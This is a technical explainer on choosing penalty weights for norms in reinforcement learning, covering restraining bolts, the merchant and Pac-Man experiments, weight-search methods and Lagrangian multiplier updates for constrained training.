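A lower discount factor would remove the contradiction. With γ = 0.5, any r between about 52 and 6,659 works. But 100 points for a sale ten steps away would then count as only 0.1, so the merchant would have little reason to go to the market. The researchers also point out that the designer may already have tuned γ to suit the task.

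Penalties remove the upper limit instead. If the merchant loses r points for taking wood and earns nothing for leaving it alone, then for any r the first policy is worth 75.4 and staying with the bandits is worth −10.3. Any penalty above 103.1 is then enough.

A designer could also reward the agent only when a norm is in force and the agent obeys it. The agent would then earn no points on empty roads, but a car rewarded for each stop at an occupied crossing would have a reason to seek out pedestrians. With penalties, the best possible total for a norm is zero, which an agent can reach without ever bringing the norm into force.

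### Putting the norms in order

If the norms never conflict, the target in the 2025 paper is a policy that, from every state, minimizes the expected number of violations of every norm at once, with later violations discounted. Neufeld and colleagues call this a maximally compliant policy.

They prove that a maximally compliant policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is optimal for every norm considered separately. The policy takes that action in each state. The converse is also true, since any action a maximally compliant policy takes must be optimal for each norm. The condition applies to all states, including those the agent would never visit, so a conflict in even one of those states rules out such a policy.

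If norms conflict, the designer ranks them. An *ordered* normative restraining bolt consists of the labels for states and actions, the violation formulas, and a ranking without ties. It contains no penalties, because the algorithm computes them. The target is now a prioritised compliance policy, meaning one selected by the strict priority order, with the task ranked last. Such a policy always exists, because each step of the selection leaves at least one policy. If a maximally compliant policy exists, every ranking of the norms leads to the same violation counts.

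To get from the ranking to the weights, the researchers use convex hull value iteration and the linear program from the previous section.

### Reaching the market before sunset

The researchers tested the method on the merchant game mentioned earlier. The merchant earns points for gathering resources and for unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can fight them off, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails. Without norms, it takes the route with the most resources and fights whenever bandits attack.

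In the first experiment, the sunset norm ranks above the ban on dangerous areas. The two conflict because the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. With the ban alone, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. The computed weights are 15.5 for the sunset norm and 57.5 for the ban. With both norms at these weights, the merchant crosses the first dangerous area and then avoids a second one, even though the route through the second area has more resources.

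The sunset norm can rank above the ban and still have the smaller weight, because the task already rewards part of what the sunset norm demands. Suppose that the trip through one dangerous area has a task value of 45, the trip through both has 100, and staying at home has 0. Both trips reach the market in time, and there is no discounting. Crossing the second area adds 55 to the task value and one violation, so the ban needs a weight just above 55 to outweigh the gain. The trip through one area then scores about 45 − 55 = −10. Staying at home violates only the sunset norm, so it scores minus that norm's weight. The sunset norm therefore needs a weight just above 10 to make staying at home score lower than the trip.

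If both trips were worth 15 units more, the trip through one area would score about 5, and any positive weight on the sunset norm would be enough, though the norm would still rank first.

Discounting has the opposite effect, because the automaton registers a missed deadline only when the deadline arrives. If sunset is 20 steps away and γ is 0.9, a violation at sunset counts only 0.12 times as much as one at the start of the run. A norm with a distant deadline can therefore need a much larger weight than one the agent would violate straight away, even if both violations bring the same gain.

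### Duties that arise after a violation

Some norms, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only once the agent has broken another norm. In AIhub's driving example, a car should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front.

A single formula for compliance can't guide an agent once it has broken a norm. Suppose the formula requires a merchant never to enter a dangerous area and, if bandits attack it there, to hand over its goods. If the merchant never enters, it meets both requirements, so the second adds nothing. Once it enters, the formula is false whatever it does next, so it has no reason to hand over its goods. A restraining bolt keeps the two norms separate, so the merchant receives one penalty for entering and another for refusing to hand over its goods.

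To test these two norms, Neufeld and colleagues forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it couldn't avoid the first dangerous area. The algorithm computed weights of 2.9 for the ban on dangerous areas and 67.7 for the duty to hand over the goods. The merchant entered the first area, gave up its goods and avoided the second area. It violated the ban as rarely as possible and never violated the duty, so the ranking of the two norms made no difference. In 2024, the researchers had obtained the same behaviour with hand-chosen penalties of 5 and 120.

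The ban needed a weight of 57.5 in the sunset experiment but only 2.9 here, probably because the merchant in the sunset experiment could fight its way through the second area and keep everything it carried. Here, it would have to give up its goods or lose 67.7 points for fighting. That already makes the second area unattractive, so the ban needs only a small penalty. The designer therefore can't assume that 2.9 would still be enough without the duty to hand over the goods.

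### Permissions and suspended norms

A permission is an exception to another norm, so its weight has the opposite sign. In the third experiment, a norm forbids the merchant to extract wood, and a permission allows it to do so if it isn't carrying any. The formula for the exception is

♢(at tree ∧ ¬has wood ∧ extract).

The algorithm computed a weight of 88.1 for the ban, and the researchers gave the permission −88.1. If the merchant takes wood while carrying none, both formulas become true and the two weights cancel. If it takes more wood while still carrying some, only the ban applies and the merchant loses 88.1 points.

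The permission took effect after 15 steps, and its weight was zero until then. The merchant passed the first tree without taking wood, took some from the second once the permission applied, and obeyed the ban from then on.

A designer who suspends the ban has to suspend the permission too. Otherwise, the merchant would earn 88.1 points for taking wood, and the permission would become an incentive.

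Suspending a norm requires no retraining. The agent keeps a separate table of long-run values for each objective, and when it chooses an action, it multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. Setting a norm's weight to zero removes that norm from the sum. An agent trained on a single combined reward has only one table, so nobody can remove a norm's penalties from it afterwards.

If the designer suspends one norm, the weights of the others may be too low. The delivery robot from the earlier sections goes the long way at weights of 1.5 for cutting off pedestrians and 3.01 for crossing the courtyard. Without the norm about pedestrians, the straight route scores 10 − 3.01 = 6.99 and the long way still scores 4, so the robot drives through the courtyard even though the norm against doing so is still in force. The penalty for cutting off pedestrians had helped to keep it out. On its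 own, the courtyard norm needs a weight above 6.

To find the new weights, the designer has to solve the linear program again with the suspended norm's weight fixed at zero. Neufeld and colleagues note that the designer doesn't need to recompute the hull.

The stored values have a further problem, which the researchers don't discuss. Each value holds only if the agent follows its trained policy from the next step on. Suppose a side street leads to a gate that a norm forbids the robot to pass. Passing the gate has a task value of 8, turning back has 2, and the long way around has 4. The stored value of entering the side street is 2, because the trained robot turns back at the gate. If the designer suspends the norm, the stored value is still 2, so the robot keeps taking the long way and never reaches the gate it may now pass. It could correct this value only by learning further.

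The agent also doesn't plan for changes in the norms, because it chooses each action using the current weights. At step 14, the merchant has no reason to wait beside a tree for a permission that starts at step 15.

### What the computation costs

Computing the two weights for the sunset experiment took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The other two experiments needed only a machine with 16 GB, and the researchers describe those computations as fairly trivial. The computation for the experiment with the bandits was probably easier partly because forcing the merchant towards the market left it with far fewer policies.

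Norms that span several steps make the problem larger, because the algorithm has to consider every reachable combination of environment state and automaton states. An immediate obligation adds no combinations, because its automaton returns to the initial state after every violation. An achievement or maintenance obligation can double the number of combinations, since the duty may or may not be open, so ten such norms could multiply it by 1,024. In the worst case, the number of policies on the hull grows exponentially with the number of combinations.

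Translating a formula into an automaton can also take a lot of computation in theory, since the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. In practice, the number and nesting depth of temporal operators matter most, and the formulas for most norms contain only one or two such operators.

The designer computes the weights only once, before training starts. Tracking the norms during training takes little computation, because each automaton's next state is an entry in a table, whereas some earlier methods ran a theorem prover or a similarly complex algorithm at every step. For larger environments, the obstacle is computing the weights, which Neufeld and colleagues judged infeasible for their version of Pac-Man in 2026.

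## Searching for weights when exact computation is too large

In a large environment, the convex hull contains too many policies for an algorithm to compute them all. A designer can instead choose weights, train an agent with them, and adjust them based on how it behaves. Two recent methods automate this loop. The Ethical Weight Finder takes about half a dozen training runs but handles only one norm or moral objective, while the method that Neufeld and colleagues used for Pac-Man handles several norms at once and takes hundreds of runs.

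### Halving the interval

In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed the Ethical Weight Finder for games in which several agents learn at once. Each agent has its own task and a moral objective, and the designer combines the two into one reward using a single weight w.

The method starts with a reference policy, which shows how well the agents can do on the moral objective. To find it, the researchers wrote a learning algorithm that strictly prioritizes the moral objective over the task. In an earlier version of the work, *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) trained the reference policy with one very large weight. That choice was awkward because they also warn that very large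 rewards can destabilize neural network training and lead agents to neglect their task.

The reference policy already behaves as the designer wants. The weight is for other people's agents, which may train in the same environment with a different algorithm. A binary search finds it:

1. Start with an interval from 0 to an upper limit that the designer believes is sufficient.
2. Train the agents with the weight in the middle of the interval.
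3. If their moral total is within a tolerance τ of the reference policy's, make this weight the new upper end. Otherwise, make it the new lower end.
4. Repeat until the interval is no wider than a chosen precision ε, and return the upper end.

Suppose the delivery robot has only norm 1, so that any weight above 1.5 makes it give way to pedestrians. With an upper limit of 10 and a precision of 0.2, the search tries 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.875, 1.5625 and 1.40625. The robot drives straight through the crowd at 1.25 and 1.40625 and takes the detour at the other four weights, so the search returns 1.5625. Each run halves the interval, so even with an upper limit of 1,000 the search would need only 13 runs.

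This works only if there is a single threshold, with every weight below it too low and every weight above it sufficient. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume that there is. For one agent that always finds the best policy, a short argument proves that the moral total can't fall as the weight rises. Let policy A be best at weight w and policy B at a higher weight w′, and write T for a policy's task total and M for its moral total. Then

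T(A) + w · M(A) ≥ T(B) + w · M(B) and T(B) + w′ · M(B) ≥ T(A) + w′ · M(A).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the task totals leaves (w′ − w) · (M(B) − M(A)) ≥ 0, so B's moral total is at least as high as A's.

The argument doesn't carry over to several agents. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria with different moral totals, so the result of testing a weight depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

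Training with neural networks also adds randomness, and the search tests each weight only once. If the robot happened not to learn the detour at 2.5, the search would continue between 2.5 and 5 and return about 2.66, which is higher than necessary but still sufficient. It would do more harm if the robot happened to take the detour at 1.25, because the search would then return at most 1.25, and a properly trained robot with that weight would drive through the crowd.

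The search never tests the upper limit itself. If the designer sets this limit too low, every test fails and the search returns the limit anyway.

### The Gathering Game

The researchers tested the method on a version of the Gathering Game, a grid world where five agents collect apples for 500 steps and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple and inefficient ones in 15%. A donation box holds up to 15 apples, and the inefficient agents can't survive unless the others donate.

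For the task, an agent earns 1 point for each apple. It loses 1 point for each apple it donates and for each step it has fewer than 40 apples. For the moral objective, it earns 0.7 points for donating an apple it doesn't need and loses 1 point for taking one from the box when it already has enough. The game has more than 10^64 states, while the WalkRoom grids that took almost five hours to solve exactly have fewer than a million.

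Mayoral-Macau and colleagues searched for weights between 0 and 10 with a precision of 0.2, once for a population with two efficient agents and once for a population with four. They then trained new agents with the weights they found.

| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight found | 2.5 | 1.71875 |
| All five survive: trained with a weight of 0 | 10% | 66% |
| All five survive: reference policy | 100% | 99% |
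| All five survive: new agents at the weight found | 100% | 98% |

Both weights are plausible. A donation loses 1 task point and gains 0.7w, so it is worthwhile once w is above about 1.4. If donating also uses a step in which an efficient agent could have tried for another apple, the loss rises to as much as 1.85 points and the threshold to about 2.6.

The new agents learned independently, while the agents in the search had shared information during training. The weights therefore worked for an algorithm that hadn't been used to find them. This only modestly supports the researchers' aim of an environment that works for any learner, because both algorithms are versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a neural network's policy in small steps.

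The test for a sufficient weight was fairly loose. Its tolerance of 4 points was about 10% of the reference policy's moral total in the first population and 14% in the second. The test also used the sum of the agents' moral totals, so it could miss what happened to a single agent. In the population with four efficient agents, the moral total hardly changed, but the one inefficient agent's task total fell from −7.9 under the reference policy to −18.1. The researchers found that the efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster, which left fewer for the others. The inefficient agent still survived in nearly every game, but it probably spent more steps short of apples.

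*Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a workshop version of the paper by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, reports that a weight of 5 lowered the agents' task totals and barely raised their moral totals. In theory, a weight far above the threshold selects the same policy as one just above it. One possible explanation is that weights of 2.5 and 1.72 only bring the agents close to the reference policy, so a higher weight can still raise the moral totals slightly while greatly lowering the task totals. Another is the unstable training that the 2024 paper warns of. The evidence is limited, since a search that starts from 10 tries only one weight as high as 5 and trains with it once per population.

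Each population needed seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search. The researchers report a total of 420 million steps. The six search runs account for all of these, at 70 million each, so the total seems to exclude the 80 million steps for the reference policy.

Binary search doesn't extend easily to two norms. For the delivery robot, weights are sufficient if w₂ is above 3 and 2w₁ + w₂ is above 6. These weights form a region of a plane, so there is no single threshold for the search to find.

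### A car that never leaves the garage

The Ethical Weight Finder also depends on a strict priority order for its reference policy. Such an order can select a policy that nobody wants, as in Neufeld and colleagues' example of the self-driving car that never leaves the garage. They argue that norms need some margin for error, and would accept slightly more violations of a high-ranking norm if this greatly reduced violations of a lower one.

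The delivery robot likewise stays parked under a strict order if the long way has 0.01 expected violations of norm 1, and a weighted sum gives the same result only if w₁ is above 400. An algorithm that computed such a weight would meet its target exactly, even though the robot would never deliver anything.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a score for observed behaviour:

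score = (task total / highest possible task total) + Σ b^rank · (1 − violations / most possible violations).

The sum runs over the norms. The task total and the violations are averages over sample runs, and dividing them by their maximum scales them to between 0 and 1. Ranks count up from 1 for the lowest-ranked norm, and two norms may share a rank. The designer chooses the base b, which is at least 1. With b = 10, a norm of rank 2 counts ten times as much as a norm of rank 1 and a hundred times as much as the task.

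For the delivery robot, norm 1 has rank 2 and norm 2 has rank 1. The robot can violate norm 1 at most twice and norm 2 at most once, and the highest task value is 10.

| Policy | Score | At b = 5 | At b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 0.7 + b² | 25.7 | 100.7 |
| Long way | 0.4 + 0.995b² + b | **30.275** | 109.9 |
| Parked | b² + b | 30 | **110** |

The long way beats parking when 0.4 is more than 0.005b², so b must be below about 8.9. At b = 10, the value the researchers used in their experiments, the robot stays at the depot. This happens because, by an older theorem they cite, the score always selects the same policy as the strict order once b is large enough. The score avoids the garage problem only if b is small enough for the risks involved.

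The limit on b also depends on the designer's figure for the maximum possible number of violations. If that figure were 20 instead of 2 for norm 1, the same risk would count a tenth as much, and the robot would deliver at any b up to about 28.

This score is itself a weighted sum. Multiplied by the highest task total, it gives each norm a weight of

b^rank · highest task total / most possible violations,

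which is 5b² for norm 1 and 10b for norm 2. At b = 8.94, the weight for norm 1 is 400, the threshold found above. If training always found the best policy and discounting made no difference, the designer could simply train with these weights and skip the search. The search is useful because training is imperfect, and the weights that produce the best behaviour in practice may be very different from the ones in the score. The designer can also use a score that isn't a weighted sum, for example one with a bonus for staying under some number of violations.

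### Using past trials to choose the next weights

Neufeld and colleagues treat the weights like any other setting of a learning algorithm and tune them by Bayesian optimisation, a family of search methods that use the results so far to decide what to try next. In each trial, they choose a weight for each norm, train agents with those weights, let the agents act, and then compute the score.

The researchers use the tree-structured Parzen estimator to choose the next weights. It divides past trials into a better and a worse group and estimates how the weights are distributed in each. It then proposes weights that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. It doesn't need a model of the environment or assume a single threshold.

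As a check, the researchers ran the search on the merchant game, for which Neufeld and colleagues had computed exact weights in 2025. The search found different weights because it doesn't minimize them, but the merchant learned the same policy.

### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

The main test was a small version of Pac-Man with 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all. He loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches him. Eating a power pellet lets him eat ghosts for a while, for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 1,795.

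The researchers built six sets of norms from four rules:

- The vegan norm forbids eating ghosts.
- A permission allows Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. Together with the vegan norm, it makes up the vegetarian set.
- The hungry norm obliges him to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- The penalty norm obliges him to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

The vegan, vegetarian and hungry sets came first. The other three combined the hungry norm with the vegan norm, the vegetarian set, and both the vegan and penalty norms, respectively. In these combinations, the hungry norm ranked above the ban on eating ghosts.

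For each set, the researchers ran 100 trials with b = 10 and weights between 50 and 5,000. They trained five policies per trial and tested each in 1,000 games. The best of 100 trials ranks first partly by luck, so its result during the search would have overstated its performance. The researchers therefore trained 20 new policies at the selected weights and tested each in 10,000 games.

The researchers trained some agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network, and others with PPO, which improves the policy directly. The agents learned from one combined reward because the researchers knew of no standard deep learning library that keeps the objectives separate. Suspending a norm therefore requires retraining the agent, which was unnecessary in the tabular version.

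| Norms | Algorithm | Hungry violations per game | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

The selected weight for the vegan norm was 1,637. Agents trained with it ate fewer than one ghost in a hundred games and won more often than agents without norms. They scored over 600 points less, mostly because they no longer earned 200 points for each ghost eaten. The formula above would have given a weight of about 4,490, since an agent can eat at most four ghosts in a game. For the hungry norm in the combined set, it would have given about 179,500, far outside the search range. With penalties that large,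 a food pellet worth 10 points would have little effect on training.

Pac-Man can't obey both the hungry and vegan norms and keep playing for long. His best option is to eat exactly one ghost early on. The PPO agents came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts eaten per game and violating the hungry norm in about 4% of games. They ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% they ate a ghost but still violated the hungry norm.

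The DQN agents did badly, violating the hungry norm in 41% of games and eating a ghost in at most 9%. So in at least half of their games, they neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. The deadline doesn't arrive until Pac-Man scores 100 points, and he violates nothing before then. The result resembles the robot that stays parked, whether the agents were stalling or ghosts caught them early.

The researchers had selected these weights with PPO, which had learned this set of norms better in preliminary runs. Weights that work for one learning algorithm can therefore fail completely for another. In the Gathering Game, the weights carried over from one algorithm to the other, but those two algorithms were closely related.

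### Changing the base

The choice of b affects which trial wins. Once the trials are complete, the researchers can recompute every score for another b without retraining. They did this for the set that combines the hungry norm with the vegetarian rules.

A higher b favoured weights under which Pac-Man violated the hungry norm slightly less often but ate many more ghosts he should have spared. His game score also rose, because those ghosts are worth points. A lower b gave up a little compliance with the hungry norm for much better compliance with the other, which supports the researchers' case against strict priority, at least in a game with such an uneven trade-off. However, all 100 trials came from a search for the best score at b = 10, so other values of b may have better weights that the search never tried.

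### When unselected weights did better

For the hungry and vegetarian rules, Neufeld and colleagues also report results for a second set of weights, which they call "alt. weights" and don't define. The last column below shows their score at b = 10, calculated from the published averages and assuming that Pac-Man can eat the forbidden ghost at most twice per game.

| Algorithm | Weights | Hungry violations | Vegetarian violations | Game score | Score at b = 10 |
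|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Selected | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1,223 | 92.4 |
| DQN | Alternative | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1,182 | 102.6 |
| PPO | Selected | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1,194 | 103.8 |
| PPO | Alternative | 0.07 | 0.34 | 1,200 | 102.2 |

With DQN, the alternative weights led to fewer violations of both norms and lowered the game score by only about 40 points. By the researchers' measure, the search picked the worse of the two sets for DQN. With PPO, the selected weights were slightly better.

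The alternative weights may have been the winners at a lower b, since the PPO agents broke the vegetarian rules less often with them and the hungry norm slightly more. But that wouldn't explain why the DQN agents' hungry violations fell by more than half. Chance in the search is the more likely reason, because each trial averaged only five policies. If one of the five failed to learn the hungry norm at all, the average rose by up to 0.2 violations per game, which is twice the gap between the two sets of weights. The search can therefore choose mediocre weights over good ones because of a lucky trial or a single failed run. A designer could reduce this risk with little extra computation by retraining the best five or ten candidates before choosing one.

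### Rival methods and learning from images

The researchers compared their agents with two methods from 2025, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL. Both use a planner to correct the agent's decisions when the agent would otherwise break a norm. They need a hand-written, simplified model of the game and cover fewer kinds of norms, so the researchers compared them only on the vegan and vegetarian sets.

| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
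|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched weights, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Searched weights, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

On the vegan set, the agents with searched weights did better on both measures. On the vegetarian set, OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than DQN and a higher score than PPO, so neither agent was clearly better. The agents with searched weights trained for more steps, though the planner makes each step of the rival methods much slower.

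In most of the experiments, the agents received 83 prepared facts about the game, such as the positions of the ghosts. The researchers also trained DQN agents on greyscale images of the screen. These agents ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game under the vegan norm. They broke the vegetarian rules about twice as often as the agents with prepared facts, because frightened ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. When the hungry norm was the only one, they violated it in 14% of games but won only 65% of games.

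Training on images failed for the three combined sets. The penalty for eating a ghost comes immediately, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when Pac-Man's score reaches 100, long after he could have eaten one. An agent that learns from images has trouble connecting the late penalty with its cause. Searching over weights doesn't solve this problem, since a larger penalty would arrive just as late.

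### The cost of hundreds of training runs

A run of 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core. With 100 trials and five policies per trial, a search needs 500 runs, or 2,500 core-hours. The five policies of a trial can train in parallel and several trials can run at once, so a search that would take more than three months on one core takes about 20 hours on 128 cores. Some sets needed only 2.5 or 10 million steps per run. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, all six searches took roughly 10,000 core-hours, not counting the preliminary runs or the final tests.

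The Ethical Weight Finder trained once for each weight it tried and needed only six runs, though each run was several times as long. It saves so many runs because it assumes a single threshold, but one unlucky run can misdirect the search. Neufeld and colleagues expect their method to handle more norms with modestly more trials, but none of their sets had more than three weights to tune. If the designer adds a norm, changes the task's rewards or switches learning algorithms, the old weights may no longer work and the search may have to start again.

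## Weights that rise and fall with measured violations

A search trains a new agent for every set of weights it tries. A designer can instead adjust the weights while a single agent learns. The designer first sets a violation budget for each norm, which limits how often the agent may violate it, then raises the norm's weight when the agent exceeds the budget and lowers it when the agent stays under.

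### From budgets to multipliers

A Markov decision process with such budgets is a constrained Markov decision process. The agent should

maximise V(π) subject to Nᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every norm i,

where V(π) is the task value of policy π, Nᵢ(π) is its expected number of violations of norm i, and dᵢ is the budget. The standard approach turns the limits into penalties, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − Σ λᵢ · (Nᵢ(π) − dᵢ).

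Each multiplier λᵢ is zero or more. While the multipliers stay fixed, the budgets add the same constant for every policy, so the agent maximises the familiar weighted sum, with the multipliers as weights.

At the solution, the policy makes L as large as possible and the multipliers make it as small as possible. Raising λᵢ by 1 lowers L by Nᵢ − dᵢ, the excess over the budget. Minimising L therefore means raising the multipliers of norms that are over budget and lowering those of norms that are under budget:

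λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η · (Nᵢ(π) − dᵢ)),

where η is a step size. The floor of zero prevents the multiplier from turning into a reward for violations. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current multipliers and updating the multipliers from the violations it measures.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that a version of this procedure ends with a policy that meets the budget. The proof requires the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. It also assumes that whenever a policy exceeds the budget, some small change to it would reduce violations. It doesn't show that the final policy is the best one within the budget.

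A budget, unlike a weight, stays valid when someone rescales the task's rewards. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the right multipliers change in proportion to the rewards.

### A robot that should toss a coin

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0 for cutting off pedestrians (norm 1) and 0.5 for crossing the courtyard (norm 2). The first budget rules out the straight route. The detour has a task value of 7 but crosses the courtyard on every trip, while the long way has a task value of 4 and never crosses it. The robot does best by tossing a coin to choose between these two. It then crosses the courtyard on half of its trips, and its average task value is 5.5.

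The multipliers at this solution are 1.5 and 3, the same thresholds as in the first section, though any higher value for norm 1 also works. Each multiplier also measures how much task value the robot gains per extra violation its budget allows. Raising the budget for norm 2 by 0.1 would let the robot take the detour on another 10% of its trips and gain 0.3 units of task value, or 3 units per violation.

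No fixed weight makes the robot prefer the coin toss. If w₁ is above 1.5, the robot always takes the detour when w₂ is below 3 and always goes the long way when w₂ is above 3. When w₂ is exactly 3, both routes and every mixture of them score 4, so the robot has no reason to prefer an even mixture.

### Why the multipliers oscillate

The table shows what happens if both multipliers start at zero, the step size is 0.8, and the robot always finds the best route for the current multipliers.

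| Round | λ₁ | λ₂ | Best route | Excess on norm 1 | Excess on norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Straight | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Detour | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Detour | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Detour | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Long way | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Detour | 0 | 0.5 |

From round 8 on, the robot alternates between the detour and the long way. Its average result over two rounds is exactly the best one, but a designer who stops training gets a robot that either always crosses the courtyard or never does. A smaller step size would narrow the swings of the multiplier, but the robot would still switch completely from one route to the other. To get the average result, the designer has to keep both policies and choose between them at random.

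In language-model training, researchers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which can remove the tie. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the objective is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different policies always scores higher than the average of their scores, and only one policy is best. If the delivery robot earned a small bonus for varying its routes, a weight of 3 on the courtyard and a high weight on pedestrians would make it choose the detour and the long way equally often. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead uses an update designed to make the final policy settle, not only the average over training.

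Real agents change their behaviour gradually, which causes a slower oscillation. Stooke and colleagues explain that this happens because the multiplier is a running total of past excesses. It grows for as long as the agent is over budget, so it peaks just as violations come back down to the budget. By then it is too high, and violations continue to fall. The multiplier returns to a suitable value only when violations are at their lowest, and then it falls too far. It therefore trails violations by a quarter of a cycle.

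Oscillation is still a problem in recent work. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) compares a new method with PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a learned multiplier. The new method sustained compliance with a constraint on the final state in 75% of cases, compared with 27% for PPO-Lagrangian. The new method's compliance rate still oscillated late in training.

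With a budget of zero, the excess is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. An agent that explores will make occasional mistakes, and each one raises the multiplier permanently. A small positive budget, such as 1% of steps, avoids this.

### Reusing the final multipliers

The multipliers at the end of training may not work as fixed weights for the next agent. In the robot's case, they are (1.6, 2.8) or (1.6, 3.2), depending on the round, and neither pair produces the coin toss when held fixed.

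The final multiplier may also be lower than the one that changed the agent's behaviour. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks multipliers that continue to adapt after training, while an agent improves over successive episodes of a task. On average, they peaked at a quarter to half of the highest value allowed, within the first three episodes in most tasks, and then slowly declined. A designer who copied only the last value would miss that peak. Copying a high value is also risky, because a new agent that faces the full penalty from its first step may learn to stay parked before it learns to deliver anything.

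### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues borrow a remedy from control engineering, where a thermostat that reacts only to accumulated error overshoots in the same way. Their proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule sets the multiplier to

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · running total of excess + K_D · latest rise in violations).

The running total can't fall below zero, and the last term is zero when violations are falling. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update. The proportional term depends on the current excess, so if an agent cuts its excess from 1 violation to 0.1, the term shrinks to a tenth of its size, even though the running total is still growing. The derivative term raises the multiplier when violations increase, even before they reach the budget.

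The researchers tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move to targets among hazards. In all four tasks they studied, adding the proportional term reduced the total excess during training over a wide range of values for K_I. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. In one task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

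The advantage may depend on the task and the implementation. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID rule and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. Damping also cannot make the delivery robot choose its route at random, because the robot strictly prefers one route at every multiplier other than 3.

A budget for the expected number of violations doesn't limit how many can occur in a single run. In a simulated car task from the same paper, the PID agent's safety cost averaged 13.7 per run but was 83 or more in the worst 1% of runs. One response is to learn a separate multiplier for each state, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes.

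### Learned multipliers against fixed weights

Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25% of the maximum, which would make the motors last longer. They compared their learned multiplier with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The last two columns give the best result from any fixed weight that met the limit.

| Robot | Learned multiplier: torque | Learned multiplier: reward | Fixed weight: torque | Fixed weight: reward |
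|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 73 | 2.4% | 12 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 592 | 24.6% | 3,364 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1,139 | 15.7% | 866 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606 | none met the limit | – |
| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 1,547 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,032 | 16.6% | 1,012 |

On four robots, the learned multiplier produced more reward than the fixed weights that met the limit, but on two of those robots it slightly exceeded the limit. It did far worse on the walker, which met the limit without any penalty, so its multiplier should have stayed at or near zero. The fixed weights were also easy to beat because the researchers tried none between 0.00001 and 0.1. The results do show that no single fixed weight works for every robot. A weight of 0.1 brought the walker's torque down to 14% but left the swimmer's at 33%.

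*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Roy, Girgis and colleagues, who wanted to control the behaviour of video-game characters, tests fixed weights more thoroughly. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

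With only the marker requirement, all seven weights led to compliance, and many also led to good task performance. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that complied and performed well, and with three, none of the 343 did.

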